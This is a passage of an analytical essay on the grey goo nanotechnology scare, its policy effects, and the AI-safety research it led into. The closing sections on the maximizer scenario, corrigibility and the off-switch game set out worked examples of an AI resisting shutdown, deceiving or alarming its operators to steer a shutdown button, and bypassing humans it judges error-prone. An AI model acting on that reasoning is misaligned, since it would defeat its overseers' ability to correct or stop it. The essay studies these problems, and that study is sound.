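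Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, instead of letting them drift in a liquid until they collide, as in ordinary chemistry. This machinery would also prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. He referred Smalley to *Nanosystems* for the calculations.

Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that when a robot arm pushes two molecules together, they will usually react, but rarely in the way the operator wants. The atoms have to move along a particular path, and an arm that can move in only a few directions can't guide them all. He thought only a "very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably, and that any assembler would need an enzyme-like tool and a liquid to work in.

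The mechanosynthesis experiments of 2026 worked in a vacuum, which showed that Smalley was wrong to insist on enzymes and liquid. His prediction about the short list is harder to dismiss, because those experiments depended on specially designed molecules and extreme cold.

The two men were also arguing about different machines. Smalley was attacking the self-copying nanobots of *Engines of Creation*, while Drexler was defending the desktop factory he had described in 1992, which had no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". A chemist could reasonably have rejected the nanobots and still wanted to see whether any part of the factory would work.

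Smalley ended by describing a recent talk to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston. Hundreds of them had written essays on "Why I Am a Nanogeek", and he had read the best thirty. Almost half of those thirty writers assumed that nanobots could copy themselves, and most feared a future in which the machines spread. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Thirty selected essays are weak evidence about children in general, and Smalley did not say where these children had picked up the idea. *Prey* had been a bestseller the year before, so some may have got it from there rather than from Drexler.

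But the letters leave little doubt that Smalley was worried about public support. Drexler quoted him as saying that people should not let a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" scare them away from nanotechnology, and that the NNI should go ahead. Drexler replied that the dangers were a reason for the United States and its allies to do more research. He warned that false reassurance would eventually fail and leave Smalley's colleagues facing a worse backlash.

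Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, argued that science magazines recruited Drexler and Smalley into a contest that reduced many uncertainties about nanotechnology to two opposing positions. Jones thought Drexler's machines might be physically possible but were a poor bet, which matched neither position.

### The study that Congress dropped

While Drexler and Smalley were arguing, Congress was working on the bill that became the 2003 Act. An earlier version called for a study of the technical merits of molecular manufacturing, with a timeline and a research agenda if possible. The wording changed late in the process, and the final Act called only for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves into a structure without a machine to put them in place. As The New Atlantis pointed out, chemists could already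 do this, so nobody was asking whether it was feasible.

Drexler's supporters blamed the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group for mainstream nanotechnology companies. Its president, Mark Modzelewski, mocked them for "an elaborate fantasy" about a "devious cabal". But The New Atlantis reported that another Alliance official had already admitted to a journalist that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the study.

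The admission shows that the Alliance lobbied against the study, but not that grey goo was the reason. According to The New Atlantis, the Alliance wanted to keep the public from associating its members with Drexler. This is plausible, since a company selling sunscreen had nothing to gain from a government report on self-copying machines, but Drexler's promises could have embarrassed such a company as much as his warnings. A blog post, *clash of nanotech titans* (2003), similarly accused government and business in general of accepting Smalley's view because it was convenient, without carefully studying who was right. The printed debate appeared only two days before Bush signed the Act, so it cannot have influenced the change, but Smalley's objections had been public since 2001.

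Losing the study only delayed a technical review until 2006, when the National Research Council, the research arm of the US national academies, recommended some basic exploratory experiments. But The New Atlantis later reported that no federal research money had gone to those experiments or to anything else in Drexler's programme. Molecular manufacturing had no federal budget in 2003, and losing the study may have removed its best chance of getting one. A study that produced an official research agenda would at least have given advocates something specific to ask Congress to fund.

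### Why say replicators were impossible?

Bennett and Sarewitz thought technical objections could not explain how hard and how long scientists had attacked Joy and Drexler. Their admittedly speculative explanation was that most scientists find it unthinkable to abandon promising research, so they had to believe that nanobots could not copy themselves out of control. If nanobots could, there would be a strong case for abandoning the research that might lead to them.

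This is bad reasoning, because unwelcome consequences do not make a machine impossible. Bennett and Sarewitz accused scientists of starting with the conclusion they needed. Smalley's remarks about funding fit that accusation, and so does the recollection of Jones, who took part in these debates. Jones wrote that such fears gave mainstream scientists "a strong stimulus" to argue publicly that Drexler's vision was impossible, but he said this was a personal impression and that he had not studied the matter systematically.

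Scientists had other ways to answer Joy, however. Some of his critics argued that nobody could stop the research, so people would have to learn to live with the results. Drexler and Freitas held that the dangers made responsible research more urgent. Scientists who wanted to continue their research could have taken either position without saying whether replicators were possible.

Scientists were also dismissing Drexler long before Joy made grey goo famous. A 1991 article in *Science* called him "the apostle of nanotechnology" and quoted a critic who preferred the word "nanoreligion". A few years later the chemist David Jones, reviewing a book about the field, compared it to an exhibit in a freak show of over-optimistic forecasts. Both critics objected to extravagant promises.

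The fear of grey goo may have made some scientists overstate their doubts about Drexler's machines, though it did not create those doubts. Richard Jones's list of unsolved problems gave good reasons to think that the machines would be extremely difficult to build, but it did not show that they were impossible. Smalley promised children that there would never be such a monster, which he could justify only if the machines were impossible.

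### Other reasons molecular manufacturing stalled

The simplest alternative explanation is that molecular manufacturing was too difficult or would never work. Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Open Philanthropy, 2017) lists this possibility first and says it might fully explain the field's slow growth. The later experiments give it some support. As a company, CBN Nano Technologies did not have to wait for Congress, yet by 2026 it had built only very small structures. More money might have produced faster progress, but nothing in the record suggests that a working factory was close in 2003.

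Muehlhauser also considered whether the advocates had made their own position worse. They sought publicity before they had done much technical work, which annoyed chemists who thought their own research deserved the attention more. Some chemists also suspected, wrongly, that the publicity was bringing in large grants. Drexler had published a scientific paper in 1981, but his popular book came out six years before *Nanosystems*, which made the detailed technical case, so many chemists had heard the promises before they could examine the argument behind them.

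According to Muehlhauser, the advocates were also dismissive of neighbouring sciences, which put off the people best able to help them. Drexler's open letter to Smalley is a fair example. In it, Drexler said that such a weak attack might lead people to suspect that nobody had found a valid criticism of his work, and that perhaps he should thank Smalley. Smalley was no more polite, but he did not need Drexler's support to get research grants.

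Muehlhauser compared molecular nanotechnology with cryonics, the practice of freezing people in the hope that future medicine can revive them, to see how much these habits might matter. Cryonics advocates also went to the public first and criticised the established scientists in the nearest field. According to a history by a possibly biased cryonics supporter, those scientists called them frauds and kept them out of professional societies. Cryonics has no equivalent of grey goo, yet it too has stayed small, with only about 250 people preserved since the 1960s. This suggests that a speculative field can become isolated without frightening anyone. But many scientists doubt that either technology will work, so the comparison can't show whether the advocates' behaviour or those doubts caused the isolation. Muehlhauser was "very uncertain" whether publicity and disdain had made much difference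 to either field.

Competition for grants is another explanation. Jones's blog post *Feynman, Drexler, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative* describes a story popular with Drexler's followers, in which Drexler's vision inspired the initiative and then chemists and materials scientists hijacked the money. Jones thinks this is too simple. The fields that joined the initiative, such as semiconductor physics and the chemistry of fine particles, were well established before it began, and they adopted the new label when it came with funding. These researchers had good reason to keep a rival with a more exciting vision away from the budget, with or without the grey goo scenario.

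The programme's design was also a poor match for Drexler's project. Smalley had recommended nanotechnology to Congress as "intrinsically small science", suited to individual researchers and small groups. Drexler insisted that uncoordinated science projects could never produce molecular manufacturing, and he wanted a single engineering effort in which every group made parts for the same system. The National Science Foundation would have had to bet on Drexler being right to organise such an effort, whereas it could fund hundreds of chemists' own projects without deciding the question.

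It is therefore unclear how much of the damage grey goo itself caused. It gave Smalley and the companies an extra reason to keep their distance from Drexler, whom many scientists already distrusted, and it made the most far-fetched version of his proposal the best known.

The regrets Drexler expressed in 2004, about the name "grey goo" and his delay in describing desktop factories, mostly concerned this last problem. The name probably mattered less than the delay, because Joy's central point was that the machines could copy themselves, which would have been frightening under any name. But Drexler wrote that researchers had started to abandon small self-copying machines more than a decade earlier, and Smalley was still attacking them in December 2003.

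By then Drexler had trouble correcting the public image of nanotechnology. When he and Phoenix published their paper on safer factories, the *Sydney Morning Herald* reported him as saying there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and, two sentences later, as warning that people might use it to make powerful weapons. Drexler complained about the coverage and about scientists' "false scientific denials" of his original ideas, but he did not say he would have treated the chemists differently.

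## Did grey goo lead to rules and risk research?

The grey goo scenario led advocates of molecular manufacturing to write rules for machines that did not exist. It probably had more effect on research. It gave the US Congress a reason to require studies of nanotechnology's social effects, and it helped bring about a British report that treated nanoparticles as the main safety concern. Almost none of the research money went to studying grey goo itself.

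### Rules for machines nobody had built

In February 1999, more than a year before Joy's essay, Drexler, Merkle and others met in Monterey, California, to draft safety guidelines for molecular manufacturing. The Foresight Institute, which promotes the technology, co-sponsored the meeting. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) reports that the group was still debating whether the draft was ready for a wide readership when the essay came out. They invited Joy to discuss the draft the following month, and he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. The institute published the guidelines soon afterwards.

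That version, Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines*, allowed artificial replicators, but its central rule was that none should be able to copy itself in "a natural, uncontrolled environment". A designer could make the machine depend on a fuel or an artificial "vitamin" that does not occur in nature, or broadcast the building instructions from outside so that copying would stop when the signal stopped. The guidelines also suggested expiry dates and a record of every round of copying.

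They discouraged any design that could evolve. If a replicator carried its own blueprint, the blueprint had to be encrypted. With an ordinary blueprint, a copying error might change a single part, and a few of the altered machines might spread better than the original. With suitable encryption, one error would scramble the whole blueprint, so the altered machine could not build anything.

The drafters preferred incentives, such as cheaper insurance for companies that complied, and hoped that the organisations funding research would adopt the rules. They did not endorse a treaty, arguing that a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it. Freitas, who reviewed the draft, went further in his own paper and called for a moratorium.

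Freitas and Merkle endorsed an early version of the guidelines in their book, and Merkle attached them to his testimony to Congress in June 1999. But Jacobstein, who led the revisions, named no funder or company that had adopted the guidelines by 2006. He conceded that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had "made acceptance difficult".

The drafters modeled the Foresight guidelines on the rules for genetic engineering that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in the 1970s. Privately funded laboratories followed the NIH rules even though they did not have to, and the NIH later relaxed them. Biologists could already do the experiments those rules covered, and the NIH was paying for many of them, so it could withhold money from a laboratory that broke the rules. But nobody was doing the experiments that the Foresight guidelines covered, so no one could break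 the guidelines or test whether dependence on an artificial vitamin would stop a replicator.

Writing rules early still has some merit, because engineers can give up a dangerous design more easily before they have built a business on it. But rules for an imagined machine go out of date when ideas about the machine change. After Phoenix and Drexler argued that factories did not need replicators, Jacobstein rewrote the guidelines as scorecards, on which scientists, companies and governments could rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. In this 2004 version, the Foresight Institute asked designers to leave self-replicating machines out of manufacturing systems. Seven of the eight items on the industry scorecard concerned molecular manufacturing or replicators, so a company selling sunscreen could comply with those seven without changing anything. In the remaining item, which concerned existing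 products, Foresight asked for faster toxicology and for precautions against inhaling carbon nanotubes, which are microscopic cylinders of carbon.

### What Congress wrote into law

The NNI had promised research on ethical, legal and social effects from the beginning, following the example of the Human Genome Project. Bennett and Sarewitz thought the promise also echoed advice given in 1999 by a presidential committee on information technology, which Bill Joy then co-chaired. Grey goo therefore did not start this research, though it may have helped turn the promise into a legal duty.

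On 9 April 2003 the House Committee on Science held a hearing on the societal implications of nanotechnology. The witnesses included Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, and Ray Kurzweil, a technologist who accepted some of Drexler's technical assumptions. Congress therefore heard from people who took molecular manufacturing seriously, although it later dropped the study of its feasibility. The committee asked each witness how to make research and debate about ethics part of research and development. Langdon Winner, a scholar of technology and politics, warned against copying the Human Genome Project too closely. The project's ethics researchers worked separately from the geneticists, and no policymaker had to act on their findings.

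The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003 went further than the genome project in this respect. *Contradictory intent* (Fisher and Mahajan, 2006) examined its wording. Congress told the programme to fund research on ethical, legal and environmental concerns, to make nanotechnology research centres address such concerns in their own activities, and to combine this research with the laboratory work "insofar as possible". The programme also had to hold regular public discussions, such as citizens' panels and consensus conferences, in which members of the public question experts and write down their conclusions.

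Fisher and Mahajan thought the Act's most radical demand was to combine ethical research with laboratory research. As far as they knew, no federally funded technology programme had ever let research on social concerns influence the detailed design of its products. But the Act also required the programme to speed up private companies' use of nanotechnology, and Congress did not say which duty should take priority if careful reflection delayed a product.

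One clause listed the use of nanotechnology in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" among the concerns to consider. Superhuman AI appeared in a US statute the same year Bostrom published his paperclip example. Bennett and Sarewitz, who interviewed the staff who drafted the bill, reported that the clause reflected the worries of a single representative. Fisher and Mahajan thought it could be either a sensible precaution against an uncertain but very serious danger or an empty concession to popular fears.

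Bargaining also did much to shape other clauses. Science bills usually pass Congress by unanimous consent, so one member can block them. Republican staff and the White House opposed compulsory public participation, but a Democratic representative secured it in exchange for her support. Senate staff wanted a national centre for research on social effects, partly because they thought it could go to the University of South Carolina, in the home state of the committee's senior Democrat. Only the link between ethical and laboratory research seems to have come mainly from a lesson about policy. The drafters knew that the genome project had lacked such a link, and a staff member told Bennett and Sarewitz that including it was "common sense".

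Mody (2008) gave grey goo more credit in *The larger world of nano*, writing that the Act's social provisions were meant "in large part" to help nanoscientists counter Joy's essay and Crichton's *Prey*. Bennett and Sarewitz also saw the provisions as a response to the public debate that began around the time of Joy's essay, and thought Congress might have learned from earlier disputes over nuclear power and genetically modified food. Joy and Crichton probably help explain why members of Congress cared about the subject, but not which duties the Act included.

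### How little money followed

Bennett and Sarewitz estimated that the National Science Foundation committed about $10 million to societal-implications research in the initiative's first four years. Federal agencies spent about $2.7 billion on nanotechnology over the same period, so the share was under 0.4%. By law, the Human Genome Project had to spend 5% on such research, which for nanotechnology would have been about $135 million. In 2003 the House Science Committee voted down an amendment that would have reserved at least 5% of the new programme's money for social and ethical research.

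The Act did have some effect on funding. In August 2004 the foundation invited bids for a Center for Nanotechnology in Society at about $2.6 million a year, roughly what it had been spending each year on the whole subject. It eventually funded a network, with centres at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. By 2008, according to Mody, about 4% of federal nanotechnology funding went to social research, education and public outreach. That share includes spending on activities such as museum programmes, so research funding did not necessarily rise tenfold.

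The new researchers did not study grey goo either. Rip and van Amerom, in *Emerging De Facto Agendas Surrounding Nanotechnology*, pointed out that the Act allowed the government to fund such studies, but that the US programmes on ethical and social effects left out the possible harms of molecular manufacturing. Social scientists had shown hardly any interest in nanotechnology of any kind before the funding appeared. Once it was available, they studied subjects such as the history of microscopes and ways to involve the public.

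### From goo to particles

Unlike replicators, nanoparticles were already on sale, and some evidence suggested they could do harm. Issues in Science and Technology's *Getting Nanotechnology Right the First Time* describes several early experiments. Carbon nanotubes caused unusual lesions within 30 days when researchers put them into the lungs of rats and mice. Buckyballs damaged brain cells in largemouth bass. Other particles passed from the lungs into the bloodstream, or travelled from the nose to the brain along the nerves used for smell. The doses and methods did not necessarily match what a worker or customer would encounter, so these results justified more research but did not prove that products were dangerous.

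In March 2002 scientists at Rice University told the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that engineered nanomaterials might accumulate in the human body. The ETC Group took up the issue that summer, and in January 2003 it called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. Many promoters of nanotechnology responded by denying any risk. Greenpeace UK published a more moderate report in July 2003 that did not call for a moratorium, but Mark Modzelewski of the NanoBusiness Alliance described the report as "industrial terrorism".

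Rip and van Amerom date the decisive change to 2004. Toxicologists presented early results to the American Chemical Society, and in May the reinsurance company Swiss Re compared the risks of nanotubes with those of asbestos. A rival, Munich Re, had issued a more general warning in 2002 and got very little response. By 2004 there was more evidence, and companies could not easily dismiss an insurer as extremist, since insurers would have to pay if the products harmed people.

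The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published their report that July. The British government had commissioned it in June 2003, weeks after the *Mail on Sunday* put Prince Charles's supposed fear of grey goo on its front page. According to Rip and van Amerom, the report dismissed grey goo as not worth researching, on the grounds that Drexler's molecular manufacturing was fiction. Jones's technical doubts could not support so strong a verdict. The report advised caution about releasing nanoparticles into the environment because little was known about their effects. It also recommended that the government spend £5 million to £6 million a year for ten years on the methods and instruments researchers needed to test nanomaterials properly.

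By then, hardly anyone still defended the grey goo scenario. The ETC Group, which had listed it as a possible concern in 2003, now denied raising it, and Prince Charles denied ever believing in it. Rip and van Amerom suspect that both had used grey goo to draw attention to other risks and dropped it when they risked looking foolish. In October, Rice University set up an international council on nanotechnology safety, whose members included campaign groups, DuPont and even the NanoBusiness Alliance.

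Funding for safety research grew, though by less than officially reported. The US government spent $8.5 million on environmental and health research in 2004, under 1% of its nanotechnology budget. The NNI later claimed $68 million for 2006. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group in Washington, checked the grants and found that the NNI had overcounted by $55 million and missed $8 million of relevant work. The corrected total of about $21 million was more than double the 2004 figure, if both counts used similar definitions. For 2009 the NNI planned to spend $76.4 million. The campaign group Environmental Defense had asked for at least $100 million a year, noting that the EPA alone had been spending $40 million to $60 million a year on ordinary airborne particles.

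### Fear of public fear

Scientists expected a backlash, which gave them their own reason to support public consultation. The German nanoscientist Wolfgang Heckl worried in 2002 that readers frightened by *Prey* would call their senators, which "could have a real impact on our funding". At the House hearing, the chemist Vicki Colvin, who directed the Rice centre, warned that public reaction to nanotechnology could go from "wow" to "yuck", as it had with genetically modified food.

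The Dutch philosopher of science Arie Rip thought such fears revealed more about scientists than about the public. Rip (2006), in *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists*, used the term "folk theory" for a belief that people form through their work and act on without checking it systematically. One example was the "wow-to-yuck" pattern. *Nanophobia-phobia* (2006), a blog post on the article, explains Rip's objection that genetic engineering had critics from the start, so there was no early public enthusiasm to lose. He called the scientists' dread of public fear "nanophobia-phobia". Soft Machines' *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists* picks out his most telling example, the widespread fear among insiders that a film of *Prey* would turn people against the field.

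Rip had seen something similar in 1982, when he studied attitudes to chemistry. The public was less enthusiastic than the chemists, but much less hostile than the chemists expected. Surveys on nanotechnology mostly support him. One found that people who knew *Prey* had more positive views of nanotechnology than those who did not. People who already like technology may be more likely to read technological thrillers, so this does not show that the novel won anyone over, but it is hard to reconcile with a panic. Mody also reports a 2007 survey in which 1,015 American adults and 363 leading US nanoscientists answered the same questions.

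| Harm that nanotechnology might cause | Public | Nanoscientists |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 44% | 30% |
| Loss of US jobs | 38% | 6% |
| Arms race | 33% | 15% |
| New health problems | 20% | 30% |

The scientists were more worried than the public about harm to health, the only danger in the table that toxicologists could study in a laboratory. They were much less worried than the public about the other three.

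Rip's theory helps explain why a field with little public opposition spent money on talking to the public. Organisers held citizens' juries, science cafés and courses lasting several weeks, and many of the scientists who took part assumed that people needed reassurance about nanotechnology. Robert Doubleday, a Cambridge researcher who studied such events, found that participants were enthusiastic about it. Their doubts were about the companies and regulators in charge, so more information about nanoparticles would not have settled them.

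But the surveys cannot show that the scientists were wrong to prepare for trouble. People knew so little about nanotechnology that a serious accident could have changed their opinions. Heckl's fear could also have come true without a hostile majority, if enough angry constituents had alarmed a few senators.

### Did grey goo help or delay work on nanoparticles?

The best evidence that grey goo helped comes from Britain, where the government commissioned the report that recommended research on particles just after a newspaper scare about grey goo. The scenario may also have made compromise easier, since a request for toxicity tests must have looked reasonable compared with warnings about the end of the biosphere. Rip and van Amerom describe how promoters of nanotechnology came to accept that particles might be harmful while their critics gave up grey goo.

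Others argue that grey goo wasted time that people could have spent studying the risks of real products. NISE Network's *Public Perception* describes the popular fear as "a kind of smoke screen" over more sober concerns, including health, privacy and jobs. This certainly happened to some extent in 2003, when the British science minister publicly denied that grey goo was feasible, and the chemist Harry Kroto, who shared the Nobel Prize with Smalley, accused Prince Charles of "a complete disconnection from reality". Meanwhile, companies were making thousands of tonnes of nanomaterials a year, and hundreds of products containing them were reportedly on sale. For example, US regulators had reviewed the immediate effects of sunscreens containing titanium dioxide nanoparticles on users, but not how the particles might affect life in rivers and lakes after they washed off.

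The dates do not fit this view well. About two years passed between the Rice scientists' warning to the EPA and the broad acceptance of particle risks in 2004, so grey goo cannot have delayed that acceptance by much more than that. After people had stopped arguing about grey goo, the EPA still had not said whether nanomaterials counted as new chemicals, which manufacturers must report before production. Companies also had a commercial reason to deny that their products were dangerous.

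Ordinary complacency could also explain much of the delay. In interviews that Mody describes, nearly all the nanoscientists learned about toxicity from newspapers and television, and only one had read peer-reviewed research on it. In a separate survey of 82 laboratories and manufacturers, 43% reported no special risks from the nanomaterials they handled. Those that reported special risks were more likely to monitor their workplaces.

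Grey goo probably did more to start research on particles than to delay it, at least in Britain. The policy debate neglected the subjects that neither toxicologists nor molecular engineers could settle. Mody argued that health and environmental safety dominated the debate at the expense of surveillance and job losses, which worried the public more. An arms race, which by 2004 was closer to Drexler's own main worry, also received little attention.

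Andrew Maynard, who had pressed for more research on nanoparticle risks in the 2000s, and Sean Dudley argued in 2023 that AI should copy nanotechnology's wide consultation among scientists, companies, governments and the public. The consultation did achieve something, since the trade group that complained of "industrial terrorism" in July 2003 had joined a safety council with campaigners 15 months later. But the council's members could agree only on more research and, later, mostly voluntary codes. The ETC Group never got its moratorium. Nanotechnology is therefore a better precedent for agreeing on what to study than for deciding whether companies should stop building something.

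## What research did the maximizer scenario start?

The maximizer scenario led a small group of researchers to study how to build a machine that would let people switch it off or change its goal. Between 2015 and 2021 they developed four main lines of mathematical work, and by 2026 none had produced a complete solution. In 2016 another group studied several related problems without using the catastrophe scenario, and its work probably had more effect on how companies train AI systems.

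### From nanotechnology to friendly AI

Some of the first people to work on AI safety came to it through fear of nanotechnology. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled growing up believing that people who warned about new technology were usually wrong. He first doubted this in 1997 or 1998, during a debate about whether anyone could defend against molecular nanotechnology. Some people said that unbreakable walls of diamond-like material would make defence easy. Yudkowsky replied that diamond would not stop a nuclear weapon, and that attackers had had the advantage since 1945. By the end of the debate, he had noticed for the first time that humanity might not survive.

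He already planned to build a superhuman AI, and he concluded that he should finish it before anyone developed nanotechnology. In late 1998 he told an internet mailing list that his aim was "to beat the nanotechnologists", and that grey goo would otherwise arrive within a few years. Billy Brown, another member, replied that he had never found grey goo plausible because even a fairly specialised assembler would have more parts than a space shuttle. Brown also did not trust any single being, human or machine, with unlimited power.

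In January 1999 Yudkowsky, then 19, wrote in a post titled *Re: Major Technologies* that the Foresight Institute's proposed defences might stop malfunctioning assemblers but would always lose to military ones. He thought humanity's main hope was to develop AI quickly, through an open-source project that he intended to oversee. That year he also predicted a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, but nobody has yet built an assembler.

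In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to build a "friendly" AI, one designed to be benevolent and stay that way. In *Making HAL Your Pal*, McCullagh (2001) reported for *Wired* that Yudkowsky had spent eight months writing an essay on the subject. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* set out the design, and Drexler, as chairman of the Foresight Institute, provided an endorsement that credited the Singularity Institute with starting to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots" in the picture of humanity's future.

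Bostrom had links to the same circle. His paper on human extinction grew out of a talk at a Foresight gathering in April 2001, and in his announcement, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he suggested that it might become a Foresight white paper. In the published version, *Existential Risks* (2002), he argued for building superintelligence before nanotechnology, as he later would in the paperclip paper. He reasoned that superintelligence would shorten the dangerous period between the first nanoreplicators and adequate defences against them.

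Grey goo therefore first came up in AI safety as a reason to build superintelligence sooner. Yudkowsky later called his own decision a mistake. He wrote that he had been planning to build AI anyway and had simply found a new reason for it. On that account, nanotechnology led him to think about extinction but was not the source of his interest in AI.

### The argument in steps

The formal argument behind the maximizer scenario does not depend on nanotechnology. Its main sources are Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The argument has four steps.

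1. A machine has a fixed final goal. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that a machine of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal, because intelligence in his sense is only skill at prediction and planning.
2. The machine gives every possible outcome a score, called its utility. For each action, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total, or expected utility.
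3. Utility has no upper limit, so another paperclip is always worth having.
4. For nearly any goal, the machine can expect to do better if it survives, keeps its goal and gains abilities and resources. This is instrumental convergence.

Suppose such a machine has made 1,000 paperclips when its owners come to switch it off. If it lets them, the total will certainly be 1,000. If it resists, it has one chance in a million of escaping and making a trillion paperclips. Otherwise it will fail, and the owners will melt down everything it has made. The expected number if it resists is a trillion divided by a million, or one million. That is a thousand times more than it gets by cooperating, so it resists, even though it will almost certainly end up with nothing.

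The result depends heavily on the third step. If utility stopped rising at 2,000 paperclips, resisting would be worth 0.002 paperclips on average, and the machine would accept the certain 1,000. But a limit does not remove every reason to resist. Bostrom imagined a machine whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking that it had counted correctly. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but if checking had no downside and the machine had no better use for its resources, it would keep gathering more of them for further checks.

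Omohundro called the convergent aims "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom thought the word was misleading. He pointed out that most people have good reasons to fill in their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He also claimed only that many agents would have these aims in many situations. For example, a machine might not collect more resources if it had no easy way to gather and use them, or if equally powerful rivals had already taken them all.

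Bostrom thought preserving a machine's goal was more fundamental than its survival, because software can copy itself. A machine could let its owners delete it if a copy with the same goal kept running. In his 2003 paperclip paper, he had presented goal preservation as reassuring, since a friendly superintelligence would not choose to become unfriendly. By the same reasoning, a machine with a mistaken goal would not choose to let anyone correct that goal.

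Many AI experts are unfamiliar with this argument. Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the term, yet 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. Only one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, so the percentages are rough, but some experts evidently accept part of the theory's conclusion without knowing the theory.

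### Corrigibility

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) treated a machine's resistance to shutdown as a design problem. They called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. At a minimum, the system must let its makers alter it or switch it off, and must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair a broken safety measure, or at least report it, and any new machines it builds must also be corrigible.

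Soares and colleagues studied a simple case, an expected-utility maximizer with a shutdown button. One obvious design gives the machine its normal utility as long as nobody presses the button, and a separate reward for shutting down if somebody does. They proved that the machine may try to prevent the button press if the reward is too low, or to cause it if the reward is too high.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the machine's normal work is worth 100 points and there is a 50% chance that its operators will press the button. By giving up 10 points of work, the machine can either deceive the operators, which cuts the chance to 10%, or alarm them, which raises it to 90%. The table gives the expected utility of each choice.

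| Reward for shutting down | Work normally | Deceive the operators | Alarm the operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 81 | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 91 | 99 |
| 200 | 150 | 101 | 189 |

With no reward, the machine deceives its operators, and with a reward of 200 it alarms them, perhaps by doing something harmful on purpose. It works normally only if the reward is close to 100, the value of the work it would otherwise do. The easier it is for the machine to deceive or alarm its operators, the closer the reward must be to 100.

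This matching is a form of "utility indifference", which Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed for an AI guarded by someone with a finger on a detonator. An AI that does not care whether the explosives go off has no reason to seize the detonator, but it also has no reason to maintain it. Similarly, an indifferent AI would not repair a broken shutdown button, even if the repair took little effort, although a corrigible AI should.

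Soares and colleagues also doubted that penalties for deception would work, because a clever machine would look for misleading acts that the programmers' definition of deception did not cover. They compared such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster design that would burn the bread. They wanted a machine that never had an incentive to deceive, but none of the designs they examined met all their conditions.

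Eleven years later the problem was still open, according to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems. Researchers had proposed several ways around it, some of which changed the problem. The philosopher Elliott Thornley suggested a machine that has no preference between a shorter and a longer run. It might want as many paperclips as possible in a run of a given length, but it should have no reason to give anything up for a longer one. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) defended giving an AI the goal of being shut down. If such an AI became able to escape human control, it would use that ability to switch itself off. This revives the worry that the machine would manipulate people into pressing the button, though Goldstein argues the danger is not so serious.

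Another proposal, in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), is to give shutdown commands strict priority over every other task, so that no number of paperclips could outweigh a command to stop. But strict priority could bring back the problem of the 32 paperclips, since the machine might do anything to slightly raise its chance of obeying.

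Researchers also no longer agree on exactly what they want from the machine. Soares and colleagues required that it never try to cause its own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops that requirement, because people might want an AI to encourage them to shut it down if its actions would lead to catastrophe. Other researchers now work on testing rather than design. *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a way to turn the record of an AI agent's work on any task into a shutdown test.

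### The off-switch game

Soares and colleagues thought that being unsure of its goal would not be enough to make a machine corrigible. They imagined a machine that had to maximize people's inner satisfaction but did not know what produced it. It would study whether opiates or stimulants worked better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, were more hopeful about uncertainty. Their robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are and treats the human's decisions as evidence. It can act without waiting for the human, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

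Suppose the robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the human knows whether the action is good, the human will allow a good action and switch the robot off before a bad one. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot does best by leaving the off switch alone, because the human knows whether the action is good and the robot does not.

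Human mistakes weaken this incentive. If the human makes the wrong choice a fifth of the time, waiting is worth only 3.2. If the human is wrong more than about 43% of the time, the robot is better off switching itself off. The more confident the robot is that the action is good, the fewer mistakes it tolerates. If the same action had a 90% chance of being good, acting at once would be worth 7, and the robot would bypass anyone who was wrong more than about 18% of the time. If it were certain that the action was good, it would bypass anyone who had any chance of making a mistake.

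Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off in a more forgiving model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They thought a robot should not always defer. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not offer the child an off switch. But a robot with a mistaken idea of people's values or judgement could treat an adult the same way. *The Veto Variable* cites a critique by Carey, who showed that such a robot can remain incorrigible within the framework meant to prevent it.

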